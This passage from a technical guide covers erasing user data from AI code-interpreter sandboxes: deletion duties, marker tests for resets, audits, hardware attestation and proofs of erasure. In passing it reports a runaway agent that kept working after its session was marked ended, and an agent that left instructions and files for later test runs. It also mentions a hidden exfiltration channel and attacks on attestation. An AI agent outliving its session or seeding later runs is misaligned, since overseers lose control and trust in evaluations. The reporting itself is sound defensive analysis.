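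Data can also leave without the operator or the user knowing. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's code execution environment, which OpenAI had designed to have no internet access, had a hidden channel that could send users' messages and file contents to an outside server. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, but neither the fix nor destroying the sandbox can bring back data that has already left.

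### Deleting the salary spreadsheet

Suppose the manager asks the operator of an application that uses Anthropic's developer tool to delete her salary data. The sandbox is already gone, and Anthropic's 30-day retention of container data has ended. The table lists what may remain elsewhere.

| What remains | Who can delete it | What the deletion involves |
|---|---|---|
| The uploaded spreadsheet and the chart in Anthropic's file store | The operator | A separate request for each file |
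| Questions, printed rows and answers in Anthropic's logs | Anthropic | Automatic deletion within 30 days, unless an exception applies |
| The conversation saved in the application | The operator, or the manager if the application lets her | Deletion of the hidden tool results as well as the visible messages |
| A tidied table in the operator's shared folder | The operator | A search for copies under other names |
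| The operator's own logs and backups | The operator | Deletion from the logs; for backups, often a wait until they expire |
| A saved memory that mentions the salaries | The manager or the operator, depending on who controls the memory | A review of the saved entries |
| The emailed chart | Each recipient and the companies that run their email | A request from the manager, which they may ignore |
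| Anything that a court has ordered a company to preserve | Nobody, while the order applies | A wait until the court releases the data |

The manager can do very little of this herself. She doesn't have the operator's access to Anthropic's file store, and a delete button in the application may remove only the conversation. The operator has to make that button trigger the other deletions or carry them out separately.

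The operator should delete the uploaded spreadsheet first. Until it does, any request that includes the file's identifier can load the salaries into a new container, which starts another retention period. The operator should also remove the identifier from saved conversations, because Anthropic rejects requests that refer to an expired file, and requests that refer to a deleted file are likely to fail too.

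The operator should keep the record that links the manager to her files until it has deleted everything else. Anthropic's list of stored files shows each file's name, size and creation time, but not which of the operator's users uploaded it. If the operator deletes the manager's account first, it may find several files called `staff.csv` and have no reliable way to tell which is hers.

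## Testing whether a reset worked

An operator can test a reset by leaving a harmless marker in a sandbox, ending the session and searching for the marker in the next one. Finding it proves that the reset failed. Searches that find nothing can't rule out a leak, but enough of them put an upper limit on how often certain kinds of leak can occur.

### Planting and finding markers

A marker is a random string, such as 32 hexadecimal characters, that is very unlikely to turn up by accident. The tester uses a different marker for each hiding place, so that any marker that comes back can be traced to where it was. One trial goes like this:

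1. Start a session and plant markers in a Python variable, a file in the working directory, a file in `/tmp`, the name of a background process and an environment setting.
2. Search for all of them in the same session. If the search misses one, fix the search before going on.
3. End the session the way the application normally does, whether with a stop command, by deletion or by waiting for the timer.
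4. Start a session with a new identifier and search again, once immediately and once a few minutes later.
5. Record each marker as found, not found or inconclusive.

The search script shouldn't contain a complete marker, or the search may match the script itself. The script can store each marker as two halves and join them only when it runs. An environment setting made in one shell disappears when that shell closes, so the tester should also write it to a file that new shells read when they start.

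The background process should be hard to clean up. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service that Amazon built for training coding agents. (These researchers are not the group behind CUA-Sandbox.) When a command timed out, Sandman killed the command's whole process group, but a child process that had detached itself from the group survived.

In a chat application, the tester needs to run the second search in a new conversation with long-term memory switched off. Otherwise the model might repeat a marker from the earlier conversation without finding it in the sandbox. The tester should also read the code's output directly, because the model's summary could be wrong.

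To test expiry on OpenAI's service, the tester has to leave the container alone for 20 minutes, because checking whether it has expired restarts the timer. Running 300 trials one after another would take 100 hours. Deleting the containers is much quicker, but it tests deletion rather than expiry, and the provider may handle the two differently.

### What a found marker shows

A marker in the new session proves that something outlasted the reset or returned after it. The combination of markers suggests what happened.

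| Markers found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All of them | The old sandbox is still running, or the provider restored it from a full snapshot |
| Files and the saved environment setting | The disk survived an interpreter restart, or the provider restored a file-only snapshot |
| The variable only | The provider cleaned the disk but reused the interpreter process |
| The background process only | The clean-up missed that process |
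| An uploaded file only | The application or the provider copied the file in again |

To check the last explanation, the tester can add a second marker to the sandbox's copy of the uploaded file. If the file comes back without that marker, it's a new copy of the upload.

Finding a marker doesn't prove that one customer can read another's data. Paul McMillan, who helped build OpenAI's code interpreter, explained in a LessWrong comment that OpenAI provided at most one sandbox per user, so files from that user's concurrent sessions could overlap. Under that design, a user who found their own marker in another session had found a sandbox that their sessions were meant to share. Testing for a leak between customers requires planting markers in one account and searching for them from another.

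### What a clean result leaves open

A marker test searches only what the new sandbox can reach, so it tests whether that sandbox is clean but provides almost no evidence that the old data was deleted. Suppose a provider starts every session in an empty microVM but keeps all the old disks for a year. Every trial would come back clean, even though the provider still had the payroll manager's spreadsheet. The test would also miss old data in the host's free memory, backups, the file store and logs.

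Not finding the marker in a new session is also weak evidence that customers are kept separate. If the host fails to clear a disk block, the block could go to any sandbox that later starts on that machine, and most of those belong to other customers. The marker might turn up in another customer's sandbox while the tester's own next session is clean. Testing from a second account covers only one more tenant, and there may be thousands.

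### How many clean resets are enough

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of turning up a marker, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

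*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If markers turned up in 1% of trials, a tester would still see 300 clean results in a row about 5% of the time.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied and for how long. For sandboxes, the thoroughness of the detection methods matters more than the number of trials.

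Suppose leftover data stays on one physical machine, so a leak can show only if the new session lands on the machine that ran the old one. If the provider spreads sessions evenly over 50 machines, this happens 2% of the time. Let *L* be the leak rate on reused machines. The chance of finding a marker in any one trial is then

*p* = 0.02 × *L*.

The 300 clean trials still limit *p* to about 1%, which limits *L* to 0.01/0.02, or about 50%. On average, only six of the 300 sessions would land on the right machine, and the other 294 couldn't find anything. The tester would need 15,000 clean trials to limit *L* to 1%.

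An imperfect search makes this worse. If *m* is the share of sessions that land on the same machine and *d* is the share of leaks there that the search would notice, the bound becomes

*L* ≤ 3 / (*n* × *m* × *d*).

With *n* = 300, *m* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.5, this is 100%. Even if the data leaked every time the provider reused a machine, the tester would still have a reasonable chance of getting 300 clean results.

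The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes this for patients of a particular age or gender. Similarly, a tester who could tell which sessions had run on the same machine could analyse those alone. Six trials are too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, but the exact formula would give a bound of 39%.

### Published tests of successive sessions

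No published study seems to have planted markers in a commercial code interpreter, reset it many times and counted how often the markers came back. The closest are the two ChatGPT tests described earlier: Rehberger's file listing and Wu and colleagues' test of a deleted conversation. Neither needed hundreds of trials, because one positive result is enough to establish a fault. But if `secret.txt` had been missing from the second conversation, that single negative result would still have been consistent with a leak rate of up to 95%.

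The best direct test of cleaning comes from Sandman, whose sandboxes are used for one company's training jobs. After a coding agent writes a patch, Sandman grades it by running the project's tests in a separate sandbox. By default it creates a new sandbox for each grading, but it can also clean and reuse an old one. When it creates a reusable sandbox, it records the state of the repository, installed packages, selected files, environment, time zone and processes. After each grading, it either restores that state or deletes the sandbox.

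Yan and colleagues deliberately left residue in sandboxes and compared a checked reset with a plain one. They tested each method on 787 gradings across 86 tasks. The checked reset led to no wrong grades, while the plain reset led to 64, including all 60 that followed deliberate poisoning.

Yan and colleagues report an upper bound of 3.4%, the exact bound for 86 trials, rather than the roughly 0.4% given by dividing 3 by 787. This is more cautious, since repeated gradings of one task are likely to succeed or fail together. An operator who runs 300 trials in one afternoon, in one region and on one version of the provider's software has a similar problem, and the results may be weak evidence about next month's version.

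The experiment also counted only wrong grades as failures, so a salary table left in `/tmp` wouldn't have counted, because it would change no grade. Yan and colleagues say their check is incomplete. In its normal mode it skips shared memory and deeply nested package files, and it never examines some kinds of file permission.

It also assumes that the sandbox was sound when Sandman recorded its state. One sandbox was faulty before its first use and caused four wrong grades after Sandman reused it. Nobody found the cause of the fault, because Sandman had deleted the sandbox before anyone could inspect it. An operator who finds a marker should therefore keep the sandbox running until someone has examined it.

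Timing can also hide a leak. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed pairs of runs against a small local service. The first run sent the service a value to save, and the second started with its own fresh task state. The service saved the value after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, and they replayed 50 pairs at each delay.

When both runs shared the service's stored data, the first run changed the second in all 150 pairs with a delay. With no delay, the second run's set-up overwrote the value the first run had saved, so no effect appeared. The effect disappeared in all 200 pairs when the system waited for the first run's request to finish, restored the starting value and checked it before the second run began. It also disappeared when the first run saved nothing, which confirmed that the saved value caused it.

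Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays and the sharing into their experiment, so their result of 0 out of 200 isn't a sample from real resets, and the rule of three doesn't apply to it. The experiment does show why a marker test should include a delayed write and a second search, because the old session's last request can undo a clean-up that finishes before it.

A review of the public documentation for ten systems for testing AI agents found that eight explicitly documented what they reset or deliberately kept. Only three gave explicit evidence that runs were separate, and none gave a complete rule for handling work still unfinished when a run stopped. Leftovers from one run can distort the next run's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has reported a case in which an agent left instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used.

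### Tests that examine one sandbox at a time

Researchers have tested what code can learn or do within a single sandbox more thoroughly than they have tested resets. In a comparison of five sandbox products, Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 probes in each to see whether code inside could read information about the host. They installed all five on one server with default settings. Each probe read a value, such as the processor's name, the total memory or a disk's serial number, and compared it with the host's.

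| Product | Type of sandbox | Leaks | Host value hidden | Inconclusive | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | 0 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 21 | 1 | 4 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Arrakis revealed the processor's name. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and product name. Daytona's ten leaks included the serial numbers of the host's disks.

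Andronchik and Lokhmakov never count an inconclusive result as a pass or a failure. For example, one probe read the privileges of the running program. In two products, the program inside the sandbox and the comparison program on the host both had full administrator rights, so the readings would have matched whether or not the sandbox was revealing the host's value.

Marker tests also need to exclude searches that time out. If 40 of 300 searches time out, the tester has 260 clean trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Counting the timeouts as clean would be especially misleading if leftover processes had caused them.

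None of the 28 probes tested for an earlier user's data, so a score of zero doesn't mean a sandbox starts clean. The study also leaves out isolation between tenants, attacks on the control plane and hardware side channels, so E2B and microsandbox could both score zero and still differ in how well they protect one customer from the next.

The results do help with the problem of reused machines, because a disk serial number identifies the host. A tester on Daytona's default set-up could use it to tell which trials had landed on the same machine. The products that hide the host best make this impossible, so their customers have to guess *m* or ask the provider.

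One of Daytona's results also changed between runs because of what earlier sandboxes had left on the host. In one run, a virtual disk from previous activity was still attached to the host, but the new container didn't list it. In the next run, no leftover disk was attached, so the container's list of disks matched the host's, which counted as a leak. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it to later work to test whether one sandbox could attach a disk that another can see, which would bear much more directly on residual state.

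SandboxEval covers more kinds of behaviour but only one installation. Rabin and colleagues wrote its 51 tests by hand in Python, after finding that code models produced too many unusable ones. The tests try to read system information, change files, contact outside services and carry out dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the system. The researchers replaced risky actions with safer substitutes, such as checking whether the code had permission to change a file instead of changing it.

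On Dyff, which runs untrusted code in gVisor, the sandbox blocked all the outside connections and dangerous operations. But the code could read environment variables, including some that held keys and network addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. The code could also write to `/tmp` and to `/proc`, a directory of information about running processes. In a marker test on a similar system, `/tmp` would be an obvious place to hide the marker.

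SandboxEval labels each result "Accessed", "Denied" or "Unknown". It uses "Denied" both when the system refuses and when the code doesn't return the expected result. That would be too coarse for a marker test, because it wouldn't distinguish a missing file from one that the search has no permission to read.

### Records that an operator can see

Status records are easier to collect than marker results, and they cover every session, not just test sessions. OpenAI's *Containers* describes commands for listing, retrieving and deleting an operator's containers. OpenAI's guide to Code Interpreter omits the delete command, so operators who have read only the guide may think they have to wait for the timer to run out.

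Each container's record gives its status, such as "active" or "deleted", when OpenAI created it, when it was last active and how long it can stay idle. Another command lists the files in a container, with their paths, sizes and creation times, and whether they came from the user or the assistant. An operator could use these records to find containers that its application failed to delete, or to identify files that a deletion should have removed, but the records have no field showing whether data was erased.

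On Azure, code interpreter sessions don't produce the session log tables that Microsoft provides for custom containers. The operator gets the code's output and errors in the reply to each request and has to save them to keep a record. In the salary application, that record could include printed salaries, so it would be better to log only the time, the session identifier and the size of the output.

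When an operator looks up an old session, the control plane can return "not found" based on its own list of sessions, without contacting the machine that ran the code. This is how AWS could report that the runaway agent's session was not found or had ended while the agent kept working. A "not found" result therefore doesn't confirm that a session is gone, although many operators will treat it as confirmation.

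On Azure, a "not found" error can mean that the identifier is wrong, that the session has expired, or that the container exited unexpectedly and Azure removed the session from the pool. Microsoft calls this removal automatic clean-up, but doesn't explain what happens to the session's files. An operator can test the error by requesting an identifier that never existed. If the response is the same as for the deleted session, it isn't evidence of deletion.

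Error messages can be misleading in the same way when a sandbox starts. Yan and colleagues found that Kubernetes, the system that manages Sandman's containers, could return an error after it had already accepted a request for a sandbox. A program that took the error to mean no sandbox existed would never delete the sandbox. Cancelled requests caused a similar problem. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the whole job shut down.

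Sandman now attaches a unique identifier to each request. After an error, it looks for the sandbox by name and deletes it if the identifier matches. It also repeats a deletion request until Kubernetes confirms the deletion. Both practices are sensible for any operator, particularly repeating the request, because a lost reply leaves it unclear whether the provider carried out the deletion.

Casheekar and Tangirala suggest keeping a separate record of anything that might continue after a run ends. For each item, the operator notes which action started it, which system is responsible, how to look it up, its status at the end of the run and how it could affect a later one. If the manager's script started a file conversion on another server, the entry would remain open until that server reported that the job had finished or could no longer run. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing is still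 running, since someone may have failed to add an entry.

Usage and billing records can reveal a running session that the status records don't show. If model calls from the manager's session continue after its status changes to "terminated", something is still running. A lack of calls or charges is weaker evidence that the session has ended, because a sandbox can keep the salaries in memory without calling a model, and a provider may stop charging for it as soon as the control plane marks it as ended.

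## Audits, attestation and proofs of erasure

Marker tests can't show what remains on a provider's disks, in its backups or in free memory. To find out, an operator has to rely on someone else's inspection, rely on evidence from the hardware, or use its own machines. The table compares these options.

| Evidence | Who vouches | For what | At what time | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
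| Certificate of sanitization | Whoever erased the device | One storage device went through a named erasure method | After the erasure | The person, the tool and the inventory of devices |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accounting firm | The provider's controls met stated criteria | On one date or over a past period | The scope, the samples and the provider's records |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | The provider manages security systematically | At periodic audits | That the certificate covers the sandboxes |
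| Attestation | The maker of the hardware | Which software a machine started | Usually at start-up | The hardware, and the software's behaviour afterwards |
| Proof of erasure | The device, by answering a challenge | New data filled its memory | During the test | That the device had no help and no copy elsewhere |
| Deletion report | The provider or operator | Which places somebody checked | On the date of each check | That the list of places is complete |
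| Self-hosting | The operator | Whatever it can inspect on its own machines | At any time | The operator's staff and competence |

### NIST's guidance on erasing storage

The main US guidance is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, whose second revision came out in September 2025. In the draft of that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". They describe three methods:

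- **Clear:** The organization overwrites or resets all the storage that a user can address. This stops simple attempts to recover data through the device's normal interface.
- **Purge:** The organization makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but the device may still be usable.
- **Destroy:** The organization makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unable to store data.

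After clearing or purging a device, an organization should do two checks. Verification checks whether the procedure finished properly, for instance from a tool's completion status and error messages. Validation checks whether the data can still be recovered. A demagnetizing machine can run without error on a solid-state drive and leave all the data in place, because such drives don't store data magnetically. That erasure would pass verification but should fail validation. Blancco, which sells erasure software, reports that the final revision expects both checks.

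A report from the provider's software that it has deleted the payroll manager's spreadsheet is verification at best. Validating the deletion would require checking whether a snapshot or a memory page swapped to disk still holds the salaries, which an operator can't do from outside the provider's systems.

Cloud customers have no access to the physical drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore write that cryptographic erase (destroying the encryption key) may be the only viable way for customers to purge data. It works only if the system encrypted the data before storing it and every copy of the key, including backups, is destroyed. They advise organizations to understand these options before storing anything sensitive.

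When one of several customers sharing a drive leaves, Chandramouli and Hibbard consider partial erasure, such as destroying only that customer's key, better than none. They prefer erasing the whole drive whenever possible, because data can spill into areas that a partial erasure misses.

The guidance is less useful for a sandbox's memory. It counts memory chips as storage media but recommends that most organizations concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power.

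A full certificate of sanitization lists the device's serial number, the erasure method, the tool and its version, the verification method, and the name and signature of the person responsible. An operator that rents sandboxes couldn't fill in most of this. The provider could, but normally only when it retires a drive, which may be years after the manager's session. The certificate wouldn't show what happened between her session and the next one on the same drive.

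### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The confidentiality criteria cover disposing of confidential information. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

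ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The 2022 edition lists information deletion as a possible control. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly audits in between, and covers only the activities named in its scope.

Either could cover a code interpreter, but a company can hold both without an auditor ever having examined how it erases a session. No public report seems to describe such an examination. Companies usually share full SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so an operator has to request one and look for these details:

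- whether the description of the audited system names the code interpreter;
- whether the examination included the confidentiality criteria;
- what the auditor did to test deletion, and whether any test failed;
- whether the report leaves out a subcontractor, such as the cloud company that owns the disks.

The third detail matters because auditors work from samples. Suppose an auditor checks 25 ended sessions at random and finds a deletion record for each. By the exact formula used for marker tests, this result is compatible with missing records for up to 11% of sessions. The records may also come from the control plane, in which case the auditor has confirmed only that the provider's software marked the sessions as deleted.

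Apple clearly states the scope of its audit of Private Cloud Compute, the service that processes requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone, and such clarity is unusual. Every quarter, Apple issues a SOC 3 report, the public form of such an examination, covering the previous 12 months. An independent auditor examines management's assertion that Apple's controls worked. These controls cover how Apple sets up the service's computers, keeps checking them and protects information within them. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves, although a customer who saw only the words "SOC 3" and "Private Cloud Compute" could easily assume otherwise.

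### How attestation works

An audit describes a past period, but attestation can describe the particular machine that is about to receive the manager's spreadsheet. It usually works like this:

1. As the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each program before running it.
2. A protected part of the hardware combines the fingerprints. If *m*<sub>i−1</sub> is the value so far and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the next program, the new value is *m*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>i−1</sub>, *H*(*p*<sub>i</sub>)), where *H* is the hash function. Changing any program, or the order in which they start, changes the final value.
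3. The customer's software sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number and the final value with a secret key that its maker has certified.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the value with the one expected for software that somebody has published and examined.
5. If they match, it encrypts the spreadsheet so that only the attested machine can read it.

The random number stops the provider from replaying an old signature. Step 4 is useful only if the customer knows what the published software does. A provider could pass every check while running a sandbox that copies every uploaded file to a permanent archive, as long as it published the code and attested to it truthfully.

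Attestation therefore supports a claim of erasure only if the measured software erases the data, it has no way to keep or export a copy, and nobody can replace it after the measurement. Timing also matters, because an attestation made when the manager's sandbox starts at 11:50 shows which deletion routine the machine had, but not that the routine ran when the sandbox ended at 12:05.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

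Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design intended to meet these conditions. One of its five core requirements is stateless computation, which means the service uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none afterwards, even in logs. The other four are technical enforcement of the guarantees, no privileged access for Apple's staff, no way to target a particular user, and software that outsiders can inspect.

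Suppose the manager asks her iPhone to summarize a long note about salaries, and the phone needs Apple's servers. The request goes through these stages:

1. The phone asks for available servers. A relay run by another company hides its network address, and the system that chooses the servers doesn't know who is asking.
2. The phone checks each server's attestation against a public log of Apple's software. Nobody can remove an entry from this log without detection.
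3. The phone encrypts the request for the servers that pass.
4. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.
5. Apple periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data, in case anything remained there.
6. Each time the server's security chip restarts, it creates new random encryption keys for the data disk. It never saves the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

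Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which an administrator on an ordinary cloud service might use to copy data while fixing a fault. Only specific, reviewed measurements can leave a server.

The disk protection is the strongest safeguard against leftover data because it works even if the deletion software has a bug, but it takes effect only at a restart. Between restarts, the manager has to rely on the software that deletes her request. She can't watch the deletion happen, but researchers can examine the software for ways it might fail.

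Apple promised to publish each software version within 90 days of entering it in the log, or sooner if an update became available. The phone can confirm immediately that a version is in the log, but people outside Apple may have to wait up to three months to study it.

The promise also depends on what Apple uses the service for. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that the promise can hold if Apple only runs finished models there, as Apple describes. If Apple trained models on the requests, it would be retaining data and probably could not avoid leaving a trace.

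Publishing the software has already exposed a serious flaw. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher using Apple's public research tools found it in the program that sets up the servers. An attacker who exploited the flaw could write files with full administrator rights and redirect operational data, including data about the AI work, to an outside server. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

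The fault was in Apple's own approved software, so a matching fingerprint would not have revealed it. On an ordinary cloud service, though, the researcher probably could not have examined the program at all.

### Similar services and attacks on the hardware

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. This hardware uses confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also requires attestation of the host's software, keeps a public ledger of the hardware and retains control over which software its devices will trust. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

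Other companies are building on similar hardware. Meta uses it in Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, and Edgeless Systems sells Contrast for running customers' own containers. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential TPU, a specialized AI chip hosted by AMD processors.

SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported in July 2026 that researchers had found a weakness in how some of these systems connect to their users. An attacker could let a user's software check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The manager's software would receive a valid attestation but encrypt the spreadsheet for the wrong machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none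 prevented the attack. The weakness affected Private Processing and Contrast.

Attacks on the hardware can undermine the signature. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secret keys from systems protected by Intel's and AMD's confidential computing. It requires physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers could then forge attestations that looked genuine, and they showed that this also undermined Nvidia's GPU protection. Shortly before, a team led by KU Leuven had broken Intel's and AMD's protections on older servers with a device costing about $50.

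Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. This limit is reasonable for protection against remote attackers, who can't attach equipment to a server. But a customer who wants proof that the provider has erased a file doesn't want to rely on the provider, which has physical access to every machine.

Apple does plan for physical attackers. Its main defence in its own data centres is to stop someone who compromises a few servers from steering a chosen user's requests to them. In Google's data centres, attestation for the most sensitive components also depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so forging one manufacturer's signature shouldn't be enough, although an attacker might still break both.

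### Attestation for a code interpreter

Judging by their guides, none of the main commercial code interpreters offers customers an attestation of the sandbox or its host. An operator could build its own interpreter on confidential virtual machines, or on a product such as Contrast, and check the attestation itself. For its users to gain much, it would also have to write and publish the deletion software.

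Apple's design doesn't transfer easily, because a code interpreter doesn't fit two of its rules. One is that Apple's servers keep nothing after an answer, but the manager wants her table to stay loaded for the next question. A strictly stateless interpreter would need her phone or computer to send the spreadsheet again each time. That is easy with a 400-row file, but it would be slow for a large dataset or for an agent that has spent hours installing packages.

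The other rule is that Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance, but a code interpreter runs programs that the model has just written. The provider could sign the Python interpreter and treat each script as data, but the attestation would then cover Python and not the script. A script could still save salaries somewhere that the deletion routine doesn't check, or send them to any service it could reach. The provider would have to prevent this by destroying the whole sandbox after each answer and blocking its network access.

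### Proving erasure by filling the memory

Attestation depends on a secret inside the hardware. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a way for a cheap device without such a secret to prove that it has erased its memory (*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*). Their devices were small wireless sensors that might contain malicious code. A device that has to fill its whole memory with new random data has no room left for anything else.

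Suppose a device has exactly 1 GB of writable memory, or one billion bytes. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The verifier, which is the computer running the test, sends one billion random bytes.
2. The device stores them, overwriting everything it held before.
3. The device takes the last 16 bytes as a key *K* and uses it to calculate a keyed checksum of all the others, *R*. It returns MAC<sub>K</sub>(*R*), which might be only 32 bytes long.
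4. The verifier, which kept its own copy of the random data, calculates the same checksum and compares the two.

The key has to arrive last. If the device had it at the start, it could calculate the checksum as the data came in and discard each byte, leaving its old contents in place. Until the key arrives, the device has to store all the data, which it can't compress because the data is random.

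If the device kept 4,096 bytes of salaries, it would be missing 4,096 random bytes when the key arrived. It would have to guess either those bytes or the final checksum. The chance of guessing a 32-byte checksum is 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>.

Sending the random data is the slow part. Perito and Tsudik's sensor received about 11,000 bytes a second, so it needed about a minute for its 644 KB of memory. At that rate, 1 GB would take about 25 hours, but over a connection of one gigabit a second it would take 8 seconds.

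To save calculation, the verifier can ask for a checksum of randomly chosen blocks only. If *m* of *d* blocks hold old data and the verifier checks *t* blocks, the chance of catching the device is about

*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*/*d*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

Perito and Tsudik give an example in which 1% of 5,120 blocks are bad and the verifier checks 512. They put the chance of detection at 99.94%, although their formula gives 99.4%. Either chance may be enough for finding malicious code, but sampling is poor at finding one small file. If the salaries filled a single 4,096-byte block of the 1 GB device, checking a tenth of the blocks would miss them about nine times in ten.

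Researchers have since reduced the amount of data that must be sent. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven procedures on three small devices. All were feasible, although slow devices could need several seconds, and none was best in every setting. One procedure that avoids sending large amounts of random data can provably erase only 1/32 of the memory, which on a 1 GB device would leave almost 970 MB without proof of erasure. Another design, listed by the research archive CPS-VO, proves updates, erasure and resets together by adding about 0.4% to the device's hardware.

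### Why the proof fails for a cloud host

A cloud provider doesn't meet the conditions of Perito and Tsudik's proof, which assumes that the device has a fixed amount of memory, unaltered hardware and no outside help during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) notes that a device trivially defeats such proofs if it can pass the calculation to another machine.

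Suppose the manager's operator runs the test on a 1 GB microVM. The provider could cheat in at least two ways. It could copy the salaries to another disk beforehand, then overwrite the microVM's memory and return the right checksum. The proof would be correct, but the provider would still have the salaries. Or it could leave the memory untouched and store the random data on a neighbouring server, which would calculate the checksum instead. The operator couldn't tell, because the microVM's 1 GB is only part of the host's memory.

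An honest provider could also fail to erase the salaries, because an automatic backup made an hour earlier would survive the test just as a deliberate copy would.

Bursuc and colleagues guard against outside help by timing the device's answers. The verifier sends many short challenges, each about a random part of the memory, and rejects any answer that takes too long. A helper that is further away than the device can't respond in time. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, the verifier uses 71 timed rounds to check that a device with 8 KB of memory has erased 90% of it, and a cheating device has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

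Timing can't reliably detect a helper in a data centre, because the helper can be in the next rack. A signal takes about one microsecond to travel 100 metres of cable and back. The operator is probably many kilometres away, and the delay on its connection to the provider can easily vary by a thousand times as much. Even perfect timing would show only that the microVM's memory was full of random data at that moment, not whether the earlier contents had already been copied.

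These proofs were also never meant to replace destroying sensitive data. Both groups distinguish them from methods designed to prevent forensic recovery, because removing malicious code doesn't require making data physically unrecoverable.

### What a deletion report should contain

No single proof covers every copy, so an operator that receives a deletion request can at best report what it checked. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 683 papers on agents that save information and reuse it later, helps explain why that report needs to be detailed. It notes that one successful attempt is enough to establish an attack, while recovery has to cover every relevant place from which the information could take effect again.

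Copies derived from the original are especially easy to miss. An agent might read the salary table, save a summary in its long-term memory and later turn the summary into a standing instruction. Deleting the table leaves both the summary and the instruction unchanged. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether existing methods repair such derived material, or whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

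It follows that a useful deletion report should name the systems somebody checked, the copies and derived material they looked for, and the places they couldn't inspect. For the manager's salaries, part of it might look like this:

| Place | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations | Deleted on 3 June | A search for names and salary figures found nothing |
| The provider's file store | Deletion requested for two files on 3 June | The provider accepted both requests |
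| The assistant's long-term memory | One summary found and deleted | A member of staff read all the entries |
| The operator's backups | Copies remain until 3 July | The backup schedule |
| The sandbox's disk and the host's memory | Not inspected | Only the provider's written promise |

The last two rows make the report less reassuring but more useful, because the manager learns from them that she should ask again in July and that nobody has checked the host. If the operator had written only "all data deleted", the manager would have had no reason to ask about either.

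The operator should repeat the searches after the backups expire and again after the application has been in normal use for a while. A restored backup or a delayed write could bring the salaries back after the report is finished.

### Running sandboxes in-house

An operator that runs the sandboxes on its own machines can fill in the last row itself. It can set memory to be cleared at release, turn off swapping, give each sandbox's disk its own key and record when it destroys that key. It can also plant a marker and then search the raw disk and the host's memory for it, which a customer of a commercial provider can't do.

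The software needn't be an obstacle, since all five products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison ran on a single server. A small application doesn't need much hardware either. If it handled 1,000 questions in an eight-hour day and each used five minutes of sandbox time, about ten sandboxes would run at once on average. With 1 GB of memory per sandbox, one ordinary server could handle busy periods, with a second as a spare.

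Skilled labor is the larger cost. Somebody has to patch the host's kernel promptly, configure the isolation correctly, watch for sandboxes that fail to stop and be available when something breaks. A large provider spreads this cost over thousands of customers. A small operator may understand its own deletion routine better than any provider's and still be more likely than a large provider to let malicious code escape from a sandbox.

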